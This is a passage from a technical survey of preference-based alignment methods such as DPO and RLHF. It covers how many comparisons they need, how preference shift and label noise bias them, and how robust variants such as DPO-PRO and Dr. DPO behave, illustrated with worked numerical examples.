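A learner can also choose which of its existing pairs to label. In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, it would request more than one label for the pair that decides the outcome. About 80 labels for that pair would give the unknown weight a standard error of 0.25.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) develop a method of this kind in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. According to Chen and colleagues, it relies on exploration bonuses designed for linear models, and the bound in its guarantee still grows exponentially with the reward range. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers from 2023 to 2025 on active preference collection and describes recent work that adapts D-optimal design, which chooses pairs to maximise the determinant of the coverage matrix Σ. Information in any direction increases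 the determinant, but not necessarily the smallest eigenvalue λ.

Active selection changes the coverage term but not the noise in each label. If the available pairs contain no good responses, selecting among them doesn't help, and the learner has to generate new responses.

### A logarithmic count without new comparisons

Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons can be enough even when every pair is drawn offline from the reference policy. This seems to contradict the lower bound of C/ε².

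The two results measure error differently. Kang uses temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks first. A learned reward can misestimate every reward gap between responses and still have zero regret if it ranks the best response first. For two responses with a reward gap of 1, a standard bound shows that 43 labels are enough for the majority to favour the better one with 99% probability, and 86 are enough for 99.99%. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 51,000 labels.

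Kang's theorem needs two conditions. The class of candidate rewards must contain the true one and be compact, which means roughly that a finite list of rewards can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy. And under every candidate, the best response to almost every prompt must lead all others by at least some margin Δ. Regret then cannot be positive but tiny: a candidate either ranks the right responses first or loses at least a fixed amount. Any candidate with positive regret also fits the labels worse than the truth by some minimum amount G in expected loss, so the chance of selecting one falls exponentially:

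$$\text{expected regret}\le 2\,\Delta_{\max}N\,e^{-cn},\qquad c=\frac{G^2}{128(\log 2+2b)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, b bounds the rewards, and N is the number of candidates needed to approximate the class. The ε in log(1/ε) therefore behaves like a probability of failure. Most of the other theorems also depend on that probability only through a logarithm.

The count still depends on coverage, because G is an average over pairs from the reference policy. If two candidates differ only on a response that makes up 1% of the reference policy's output, only about 2% of pairs include that response and can be used to distinguish the candidates. If each of those pairs contributes 0.1 to the loss difference, G is 0.002, and with b = 1 each tenfold reduction in expected regret requires about 530 million comparisons.

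The margin condition fixes Δ, so it excludes the targets in Kim and colleagues' proof. In those targets, half of the rare responses tie for first place, and their lead over the rest shrinks as n grows.

The condition also makes the theorem informative only for classes that consist of separate pieces, such as a finite list of rewards. Suppose instead that small steps lead from any candidate reward to any other, as in a ball of parameters. A step that changes every reward by less than Δ/2 cannot change which response is best, and neither can a chain of such steps. All candidates then have the same best response to almost every prompt, so the learner has nothing to learn. The log-linear class of Kim and colleagues does not meet the condition, because it is a ball with a centre at which all responses tie.

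A logarithmic count may still be realistic when the true reward has a clear winner for each prompt, even if other rewards in the class do not. In Kang's simulation, which has six responses and a reward with 25 weights, the best response always leads by at least 0.27, but the fitted class also includes a reward of zero for everything, which has no winner. Over the first 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the fall in regret better than a 1/n curve did (R² of 0.88 versus 0.66 on a logarithmic scale).

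The number of labels needed then depends on the size of the lead. With a reward gap of 0.1 instead of 1, the 43 labels in the two-response example become about 3,700. In the more general setting of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), the count also grows with the inverse square of the gap in preference probability. A margin over every alternative is implausible for language, because two long answers that differ by one comma probably have almost equal rewards. Kang suggests reading the condition as a separation between the candidate responses that the reference policy supports.

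The right measure depends on how the developer uses the result. If a reward model picks the best of several candidate answers, the ranking matters most. If users receive random samples from the policy, its probabilities matter too. For a penalised value gap of ε, Kang's table gives an offline count of order 1/ε. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' 1/ε² for a parameter error of ε, because the value gap grows with the square of the parameter error.

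### New comparisons from the same labellers

All of these methods show different responses to the same labellers. Kim and colleagues assume that labels follow the true preferences exactly, and note that otherwise the learned preferences converge to the labellers' preferences. Suppose the labellers prefer the longer of two answers 73% of the time and users prefer it only 40% of the time. The reward gap between the longer and shorter answers is then 1 for the labellers and about −0.4 for the users. More on-policy comparisons make the estimate of the labellers' gap more precise, but the policy's error relative to the users' gap stays at about 1.4.

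Chen and colleagues consider preference shift rare in practice because they expect the same evaluators to supply feedback in training and in use. But on-policy training needs labels quickly, and developers often get them from a reward model or another language model, as Chen and colleagues did. A developer who switches to on-policy training to reduce response shift may therefore introduce preference shift.

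## Error that remains when test users prefer different answers

Preference shift leaves an error that more labels from the same labellers cannot reduce. This error can make the trained policy worse for its users than the reference policy. Removing it requires some knowledge of how the users differ from the labellers.

### One pair of answers and two groups of people

Suppose 70% of training labellers prefer response A to response B, but only 40% of test users do. Maximum likelihood matches the share in the data, so the fitted reward gap between A and B tends to log(7/3) = 0.85 as n grows. With labels from test users, it would tend to log(4/6) = −0.41. Collecting more labels from the training labellers does not remove this difference of 1.25.

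Sampling error hardly matters here. The standard error of the fitted gap is about 2.2/√n, which falls to 1.25 after three labels and 0.02 after 10,000. Checking the fit on held-out comparisons from the same labellers won't reveal the problem, because those comparisons also favour A 70% of the time. A few labels from test users would. With 25 of them, the standard error of the observed share preferring A is about 10 percentage points, so the labellers' 70% is three standard errors from the test users' 40%.

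The shift can make the trained policy worse for test users than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, β = 1, and we treat −0.41 as the test users' reward gap. The trained policy produces A 70% of the time, and its penalised value gap for test users is 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the reference policy, which has had no preference training. At β = 0.1, the trained policy produces A 99.98% of the time, while the best policy for test users would produce it 1.7% of the time.

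In general, let $\theta_{\text{train}}$ and $\theta_{\text{test}}$ be the parameters that unlimited labels from each group would give. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\theta_n-\theta_{\text{test}}\|\;\le\;\underbrace{\|\theta_n-\theta_{\text{train}}\|}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\|\theta_{\text{train}}-\theta_{\text{test}}\|}_{\text{shift bias}} .$$

The first term, the sampling error, falls as $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the second, the bias, is constant. The same inequality shows that the error is at least the bias minus the sampling error, so the bias remains however large $n$ is and is not an artifact of a loose bound. Once the sampling error is a third of the bias, unlimited extra labels would reduce the root-mean-square error by only about 5%.

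A developer who knows only roughly how large the shift might be can use robust training, which guards against the worst shift of up to that size. With more specific knowledge of the shift, the developer can remove the bias entirely, but this requires more comparisons.

### Labels that flip at a known rate

The simplest case is random error in recording. Each label flips with probability ε, which is below one half and the same for every pair. If a fraction p of correct labels would favour A, the fraction in the data is

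$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p .$$

Label flips pull every preference towards 50%, which shrinks the fitted reward gaps, and plain DPO converges to the shrunken values. Flips never push a preference past 50%, so they cannot explain how a 40% preference came to look like 70%.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues remove this bias by changing the loss. Let $L^+$ be the DPO loss for a comparison as recorded, and $L^-$ the loss with the two responses swapped. We want a combination $aL^++bL^-$ whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct, and with probability ε the two losses trade places, so the requirement is

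$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1,\qquad(1-\varepsilon)b+\varepsilon a=0 .$$

Solving for a and b gives the corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues,

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L^+-\varepsilon\,L^-}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.1 the weights are 1.125 and −0.125, and at ε = 0.4 they are 3 and −2.

The maximum-likelihood proof also shows how many more comparisons the correction requires. Since $L^-$ exceeds $L^+$ by exactly the quantity inside σ, the correction only adds a linear term to the loss and leaves its curvature unchanged. It changes the gradient noise, however, because it replaces the clean proof's label $\ell_i$, which is 0 or 1, with $(\ell_i-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, whose variance can be as large as $1/\big(4(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$ instead of 1/4. The error bound therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor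 of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate ε | Share for A in the data, if 70% is correct | Gap found by plain DPO (correct: 0.85) | Factor on n for the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68% | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 54% | 0.16 | 25 |

For lopsided pairs, label noise increases the number of labels needed by more than the last column shows. If 99% of correct labels favour A, a flip rate of 0.1 multiplies the labels needed to estimate the gap by about 15, because every hundred labels contain about one genuine vote for B and ten false ones. The bound doesn't include this effect because it assumes that even correct labels are split evenly between A and B.

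The correction can also overshoot. With ε = 0.4, no true preference could produce an expected share above 60%, but a sample of 100 labels with an expected share of 54% reaches 60% a little over one time in ten. The corrected loss for that pair then has no minimum, and only the limit B on the parameters keeps the fitted gap from growing without bound.

A popular alternative, conservative DPO, uses the weights 1 − ε and ε, both positive. This makes training more conservative but moves the estimate further from the true value. In the example, the fitted gap falls from 0.66 to 0.52 at ε = 0.1. In an experiment with film reviews, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of 10,000 labels. The corrected loss reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The task was easy enough that clean labels gave a nearly perfect score,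 so the experiment doesn't test the factor of 25.

All of this requires knowing ε, which cannot be estimated from comparisons of a single pair. An observed share of 66% could come from a true share of 66% with no flips or a true share of 70% with ε = 0.1. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation.

### Labels randomised for privacy

A developer who chooses the flip rate knows it exactly. Under randomised response, a labeller's device reports the true preference with probability $e^\eta/(1+e^\eta)$ and the opposite otherwise. This limits what anyone can infer from one report, because the true preference changes the probability of any report by at most a factor of $e^\eta$. A smaller η gives more privacy but makes the device flip more labels, from 27% at η = 1 to 38% at η = 0.5.

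Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, put the flips into the likelihood instead of correcting the loss. They fit the reward whose predicted preferences, after flipping, best match the reports. This also converges to the true preferences. They then subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as other pessimistic methods do, and show that n private labels are worth

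$$\left(\frac{e^\eta-1}{e^\eta+1}\right)^2 n$$

ordinary ones. The fraction in brackets is 1 − 2ε under another name. Privacy at η = 2 multiplies the number of comparisons by 1.7, at η = 1 by 4.7, and at η = 0.5 by 17.

The data need only cover the optimal policy for their penalised value gap to fall as 1/n, and they state a matching lower bound. Their summary gives the rate as $1/[(e^\eta-1)^2n]$, which is fair for strong privacy but misleading for weak privacy, because it goes to zero as η grows, while labels with no privacy protection still contain sampling noise.

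### Importance weighting and its price

Under prompt shift, a developer who knows the density ratio $w(x)=\mu_{\text{test}}(x)/\mu(x)$ can use importance weighting, which multiplies each comparison's loss by $w(x)$ so that the average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on test prompts. Whether this helps depends on whether the policy class can express the reward.

If it can, weighting is unnecessary. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that ordinary maximum likelihood has an excess test loss of order

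$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(I_{\text{test}}\,I_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithm, and that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Each matrix I is a coverage matrix in which a pair counts in proportion to p(1 − p), so near-certain pairs count little. Without shift the trace equals d, which recovers the d/n rate. Their work is about regression in general, but it covers logistic regression and so should apply to log-linear DPO.

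Suppose 99% of training prompts are about billing and 1% are about data protection, while test prompts are split evenly between the two. The weights are then about 0.5 for billing and 50 for data protection.

- If each topic has its own feature, the trace rises from 2 to about 50. The shift then costs 25 times as many comparisons, with or without weights, because only 1% of the data bear on the second feature.
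- If one feature, such as length, has the same effect on both topics, the trace does not change and the shift costs nothing. Weighting would make the estimate worse, because 1% of the comparisons would carry half the weight, and 10,000 comparisons would be only as informative as about 400.
- If people prefer long answers 70% of the time for billing and 40% for data protection, but the policy class allows only one value for length, no parameter is right for both. Unweighted training tends to a gap of 0.83, which is close to the answer for billing. Weighted training tends to 0.20, the best single compromise for the test mix, and needs about 25 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

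Ge and colleagues prove that in cases like the last one, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted version converges to the right one. Unlike the guarantee for ordinary maximum likelihood, their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio.

Weighting labels by prompt cannot correct the bias in the 70%/40% example, because 70% of the labels on any one prompt would still favour A, but weighting them by labeller sometimes can. Suppose one group prefers A 80% of the time and another 30%. If the first group makes up 80% of labellers but 20% of test users, A is preferred 70% of the time among labellers and 40% among test users, as in the example. Giving the first group's labels a weight of 1/4 and the second's a weight of 4 removes the bias, but makes 10,000 old labels only about as informative as a little over 3,000 from test users. The developer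 has to know which group each labeller belongs to, how common each group will be among users, and that preferences within a group are stable.

The ratio is easier to obtain for responses, because a developer who has both the sampling policy and the current policy can compute it. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use this ratio to refit the reward model as the policy drifts, without new labels. They show that when the reward model cannot express people's preferences exactly, the unweighted fit is inconsistent for the new policy, even with unlimited data. Their error bound for the weighted fit is proportional to the largest weight W, so the number of comparisons it requires grows as W². Each pair's weight is the product of its two response ratios, so if both are 100-token responses that become about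 14,000 times as likely, as in the earlier case, the weight is about 190 million. In practice, they retrain the reward model only at intervals, and they describe raising the weights to a power below 1, which flattens them, as a way to reduce variance at the expense of some bias.

For prompts, the developer usually has to estimate the ratio. According to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), a poor estimate can itself add a lot of variance. The paper combines the weights with a first-stage prediction model so that the leading error from the estimated ratio cancels. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

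### A few comparisons from test users

If nothing is known about how preferences differ, the developer can buy some labels from test users and combine them with the old data. How much the old data then contribute depends on the bias, and a calculation for one pair shows by how much. Let m be the number of labels from test users, 40% of whom prefer A, and let b be the bias of an old dataset so large that its sampling error is negligible. If the size of b is known but its sign isn't, the best weighted average of the two estimates has a mean squared error of

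$$\frac{1}{0.24\,m+1/b^2},$$

where 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6. The old dataset is therefore worth 1/(0.24b²) labels from test users, however large it is. For b = 0.1 that is about 420 labels. For the bias of 1.25 in the example it is fewer than three.

Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Preferences*, develop a theory of this kind for the Bradley–Terry model. They wrote it for a different purpose, to estimate people's scores for M objects on one attribute, such as overall liking, with help from comparisons on related attributes such as taste. The mathematics is the same if the main attribute is the preference of test users and the others are those of earlier labellers. The method first fits one set of scores $\hat u$ to all the data, then corrects it with the target data alone:

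$$\hat\alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\{L_{\text{target}}(\alpha)+\frac{\omega}{2}\|\alpha-\hat u\|^2\Big\}.$$

With ω = 0 this ignores the old data, and with a very large ω it ignores the correction. For a suitably large ω, the largest error in any score is at most of order

$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M\phi\,(n_{\text{target}}+n_{\text{old}})}},$$

where δ is the largest difference between the pooled scores and the target scores, φ is the probability that a given pair of objects appears in the data, and each n counts comparisons per pair. The bound leaves out factors that grow with the range of scores. Target data alone give the same square root with only $n_{\text{target}}$ in it, and no δ. The old data therefore improve the bound only if δ is smaller than the error the target data would leave by themselves. As the target set grows, that condition eventually fails for any fixed δ.

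In simulations by Hermes and colleagues, using data from related attributes reduced the average error in one setting and increased it in another. The first setting had 20 objects, 500 comparisons per attribute and ten related attributes, some of them very close to the target. The error was 0.37 with target data alone and 0.26 with all the data pooled. The two-step method had an error of 0.17 when the close attributes were known in advance, and 0.25 when they were identified by testing each attribute on held-out target data. The second setting had 10 objects, 1,500 comparisons per attribute and five related attributes that differed more from the target. Target data alone did best there, with an error of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for the two-step method and 0.29 for pooling.

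The theorem assumes that the pooled comparisons follow a single Bradley–Terry model. Hermes and colleagues point out that comparisons pooled from groups with different Bradley–Terry scores generally don't. The assumption fails for a general-purpose assistant, whose users want different things, even if the labellers are a perfect sample of the users.

### When users disagree with one another

Even if only 40% of users prefer A, A may be the better response on average, because those users may have much stronger preferences than the other 60%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose as a result. In their model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers x to y with probability σ(t(u(x) − u(y))), where a higher t makes users more likely to prefer the response with higher utility. A method's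 distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac t2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-t}}{1-e^{-t}}$$

when there are many responses. Suppose a user would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. Then t is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

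The proof uses an example in which the comparison data cannot identify the best response. At t = 4.6, let 2.3% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for every other response, while the rest have utility 0 for A and 0.01 for every other response. The first group almost always votes for A, and the second votes against it slightly more often than not. These votes cancel, so every pair splits 50/50 and no method can pick out A, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other response. This is possible because the logistic curve flattens, so a preference 100 times as strong moves the vote probability only about 43 times as far from 50%.

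RLHF can do much worse than this limit, and how much worse depends on which pairs the labellers saw. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this setting, so it has the same problem. A version with t = 4.6 of the construction by Gölz and colleagues has three responses and two groups.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
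| Share of wins against C | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

In a direct comparison, 70% of votes favour A over B. Against C, however, B wins slightly more often than A because a small group strongly prefers B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward is 0.08 higher for B than for A. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, A gets the higher reward. B ranks above A when direct comparisons of the two fall below about 1% of the number each has with C, and collecting more labels in the same proportions does not correct this.

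This does harm when the policy cannot choose C. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces C and divides its output between A and B, as might happen when the labelled responses came from a stronger model. The KL limit then prevents the learned policy from producing C often, and a policy that follows the fitted reward puts nearly all its probability on B. Users get an average utility of 0.04 when 0.21 was available, a ratio of 5.2. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with t, and that it has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

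They favour Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit a reward model. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy within the KL limit. In the example, that policy chooses A. The method's distortion exactly matches the lower bound for any reference policy, KL limit and mix of compared pairs. The short proof starts from the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy within the KL limit. Between −t and t, straight lines bound the logistic curve closely enough to turn that win rate into a ratio of average utilities.

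Learning the Nash policy from finite data requires good estimates for every pair of responses, and the guarantee weakens if some responses are rare. For m equally common responses to one prompt, the bound on the number of comparisons grows as m². The analysis also treats each prompt separately, without generalization between prompts. Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion of RLHF is when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, only that it can be at least about t.

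Asking each user more than one question may help, because answers from the same person show which preferences go together. With more than one answer per user, the lower bound holds only for methods that give little probability to a response that loses to every other response. Both RLHF and Nash learning meet this condition. Another option is to personalise the model to different users instead of looking for one policy that suits everybody. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) reports nearly optimal sample complexity for a framework that does this.

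## Robust training against shifts in prompts, labels or groups

Robust training minimises the loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, a collection of distributions close to the training distribution. Theorists picture an adversary who picks that worst distribution, and the choice of set determines which shifts the policy can withstand. Xu and colleagues measure closeness either by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far examples must move on average to turn one distribution into the other, or by the KL divergence. Their two methods, Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO, let prompts, responses and labels all shift together. Other methods allow only one part of the data to shift, or limit the shift in each part separately.

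### Prompts, and why the batches must be large

If a single θ describes the reward for all prompts, that θ has the lowest expected loss under every prompt mix, including the worst, so robust training has the same optimal policy as plain training. Robustness to prompt shifts changes the optimal policy only when the policy class can't express the reward.

In the earlier example, 99% of prompts are about billing and 1% are about data protection. Long answers are preferred 70% of the time on billing prompts and 40% of the time on data-protection prompts, and the reward has a single value for length across both. Suppose the adversary may raise the share of data-protection prompts to as much as 50%. The loss is higher on those prompts at any positive reward gap for length, so the adversary chooses 50% and training gives a gap of 0.20. Importance weighting gives the same answer but requires knowing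 the exact new mix, while robust training requires knowing only the limit.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim at this kind of shift. Their robust DPO solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{DPO loss of }\theta\big].$$

The total-variation distance TV is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Although the stated aim is robustness to shifts in prompts, P and Q here are distributions over whole comparisons. In the example, going from a 99/1 mix of prompts to an even one moves 49% of the probability, so the set needs ρ = 0.49. The adversary can instead use the same 49% to turn votes for long answers into votes for short ones, which cuts the share for long answers from 69.7% to 20.7%. The possible shares now include 50%, so the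 robust gap is 0 instead of 0.20.

To train, Mandal and colleagues draw a batch of comparisons, compute the worst-case weights for it and take a weighted gradient step. Computing these weights moves a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In a batch of 10 with ρ = 0.2, two comparisons get no weight and one gets 30%. These weights depend on the whole batch, so a small batch gives a biased estimate of the robust loss.

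For log-linear policies, the theorem requires on the order of 1/ε² steps with batches of order 1/ε², up to a logarithm. The averaged parameters then have an expected robust loss within order ε of the minimum. Multiplying steps by batch size gives a total of order 1/ε⁴ comparisons, which Mandal and colleagues state and which Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare with the total for their own method in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 comparisons for ε = 0.1 and 100 million for ε = 0.01.

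Even this total seems to need an extra condition. Suppose one comparison in a million has a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the worst case puts a tenth of the weight on the rare comparison, which makes the robust loss 0.29. A batch of 1,000 almost never contains that comparison, so its robust loss is usually 0.1. For any batch size, a rare enough comparison leaves the same error of 0.19, so a larger batch alone does not guarantee a smaller bias. A chi-squared set reduces this problem because it penalizes the square of the change in weight, which tightly limits how much weight a rare comparison can receive.

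The theorem is an optimisation guarantee: it limits how far the robust loss lies above its minimum, and says nothing directly about the parameters. If the robust loss has curvature of at least γλ, an excess of ε still allows a parameter error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma\lambda}} .$$

Halving the parameter error then requires reducing the excess loss ε to a quarter of its value, which increases a total of order 1/ε⁴ by a factor of 256. Plain maximum likelihood needs four times as many comparisons for the same gain. The total also counts comparisons processed, and training can process the same label many times. When labels are reused, the guarantee applies to the robust loss on the dataset, and sampling error is additional.

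The RLHF version has a second stage that requires no new labels. The adversary controls only the prompts in this stage, because the policy generates its own responses and a reward model scores them. The theorem gives log(1/ε) steps with on the order of 1/ε⁴ prompts each, but it assumes that the worst-case weights give every prompt in a batch at least some minimum weight. A total-variation adversary normally violates this assumption. At ρ = 0.1, it removes a tenth of the weight by giving the highest-value prompts zero weight.

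### A cap on the reward gap from doubtful labels

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that letting the adversary change the whole data distribution is too conservative. The adversary can put weight on prompts or responses that rarely occur, so training focuses on reducing losses that don't matter in practice. The developer controls how prompts and responses are generated, and uncertainty about them shrinks as data accumulate. But labels stay noisy, because people are inconsistent and judge models make mistakes. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the labels.

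The simplest label set has a closed form, which Jian and Yang derive as part of TPO. Let M be the reward gap that the policy implies in favour of the response marked as better, so the DPO loss is $\varphi(M)=\log(1+e^{-M})$. The adversary may flip the label with a probability t of at most ρ. Since $\varphi(-M)-\varphi(M)=M$, the expected loss is

$$(1-t)\,\varphi(M)+t\,\varphi(-M)=\varphi(M)+tM .$$

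Flipping raises the loss only if M is positive, that is, if the policy agrees with the label. The adversary then chooses t = ρ, and otherwise t = 0, which gives a robust loss of

$$\varphi(M)+\rho\,\max(M,0).$$

For positive M the derivative is $\rho-\sigma(-M)$. It is zero when the model gives the opposite label a probability of exactly ρ, so the best gap is

$$M^*=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\qquad\text{for } 0<\rho<\tfrac12 ,$$

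and 0 for larger ρ. The cap is 4.6 at ρ = 0.01, 2.9 at ρ = 0.05 and 2.2 at ρ = 0.1. Plain DPO has no such cap: given one label for a pair, it keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. The penalty is linear in M, so it leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged wherever M is not zero, and it costs almost nothing to compute.

When a pair has many labels, the set can instead be a range around the share of votes. For the pair on which 70% of labellers prefer A, ρ = 0.1 lets the share range from 60% to 80%. The adversary picks 60% against a policy that favours A, so the fitted gap falls from 0.85 to log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With ρ = 0.2, the range extends down to 50%. Any preference for A or B then has a higher worst-case loss than no preference, so the gap falls to 0.

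Applying the single-label version to each of the same votes has a slightly milder effect. The adversary gains only by flipping votes that match the policy's ranking, so at ρ = 0.1 it can flip one in ten of the votes for A. This lowers A's share from 70% to 63% and the gap to 0.53.

The table shows the drawback and the benefit of the set around the vote share when the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β = 1. The last column is for the case where only 40% of test users prefer A, as in the example of preference shift.

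| Radius ρ | Fitted gap | How often the policy produces A | Value gap if users agree with labellers | Value gap if 40% of users prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 or more | 0 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Robust training can remove a doubtful preference but cannot reverse it. No radius produces the test users' true gap of −0.41. A set with ρ = 0.3 contains their 40%, but it leads to the same policy as ρ = 0.2, which on this pair is the reference policy. At ρ = 0.2, the developer also loses any information from the labels about every other pair on which 70% or fewer agree.

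### Vote shares and ranked lists

DPO-PRO measures the change in the vote share q with a chi-squared distance. The adversary may choose any p with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho,$$

so the worst share is $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if the policy favours the majority's choice, and the same distance above q if it doesn't, with both limited to between 0 and 1. The value of ρ therefore means something different here. At ρ = 0.1, a share of 70% can fall to 55.5%, which reduces the fitted gap to 0.22, and a share of 95% can fall to 88%. The set is widest for divided votes and closes up as votes approach unanimity.

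DPO-PRO requires an estimate of q for each pair. With a single human label, q is 0 or 1, the set contains only that label, and DPO-PRO reduces exactly to DPO. Estimating a 70% share with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 21 votes, which the developer could have used to label 21 different pairs. A reward model or a judge model can estimate q much more cheaply, but any systematic error it makes shifts the centre of the set. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), an earlier version of the work, uses a judge model to estimate q. Its task is to turn instructions from health workers, such as a request to prioritise older people, into reward functions for allocating phone calls.

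The two propositions behind DPO-PRO show that its gradient is exact and that its loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on confidence. They don't say how many comparisons are enough. The listwise method of Wu, Qian and colleagues does come with such a count. Its labels are rankings of K responses, under the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The adversary may replace a share ρ of the recorded ranking with any other ranking, so

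$$\text{robust loss}=(1-\rho)\times\text{loss on the recorded ranking}+\rho\times\text{loss on the worst ranking}.$$

The worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own order, so sorting the K scores finds it without searching all K! rankings. For pairs, the formula reduces to $\varphi(M)+\rho\max(M,0)$.

Because the adversary treats each ranking separately, the gradient from a single ranking is unbiased and large batches are unnecessary. Reaching an excess robust loss of ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rankings, compared with the 1/ε⁴ total for sets of whole comparisons. For pairs, with B = 1 and features of length at most 1, and ignoring sampling noise, the published bound gives 6,400 comparisons for ε = 0.1 and 640,000 for ε = 0.01. This too is an optimisation guarantee, and by the curvature argument it implies a parameter error of order $n^{-1/4}$. When the current policy generates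 the lists, the loss is no longer convex, and the theorem guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, which need not be close to the best policy.

The tests suggest that the radius ρ must be chosen carefully, because too large a radius can do worse than no robustness. Wu, Qian and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback and scored it by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. On clean rankings, τ was 0.36 without robustness and 0.35 with ρ = 0.05. After they moved a worse response to the top of every training ranking, τ was 0.10 without robustness, 0.15 with ρ = 0.05 and 0.08 with ρ = 0.1.

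### Dr. DPO gives weight to pairs that already fit

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Dr. DPO as robust training against mislabelled pairs. Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big],\qquad h=\log\sigma(M),$$

where h is the log-likelihood of a recorded label, and each pair's gradient gets a weight proportional to $e^{h/\beta'}$. A pair that the policy fits well has a higher h and so counts for more. An adversary would do the opposite and put weight on badly fitted pairs. In the terms used for the other methods, Dr. DPO trains on a favourable distribution near the data. In the paper's own example, two pairs with h = −0.1 and h = −1 get weights of about 2 and 0 when β′ = 0.1. At the default β′ = 1 the weights are 1.42 and 0.58.

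On the 70% pair this widens the gap. Minimising the loss gives a gap of

$$\frac{0.85}{1-1/\beta'}$$

for β′ above 1, which is 1.7 at β′ = 2. For β′ of 1 or less the gap grows without limit. If all correct labels favour A and the 30% for B are slips of the mouse, that is the right direction. If 30% of people really do prefer B, Dr. DPO overrides them.

Wu, Xie and colleagues tested random labeling errors by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, with 40% of the training labels flipped. The learned reward ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly with Dr. DPO, 57.1% with the flip-corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and 55.2% with DPO. Without added flips, the figures were 66.2%, 64.4% and 63.6%, in the same order.

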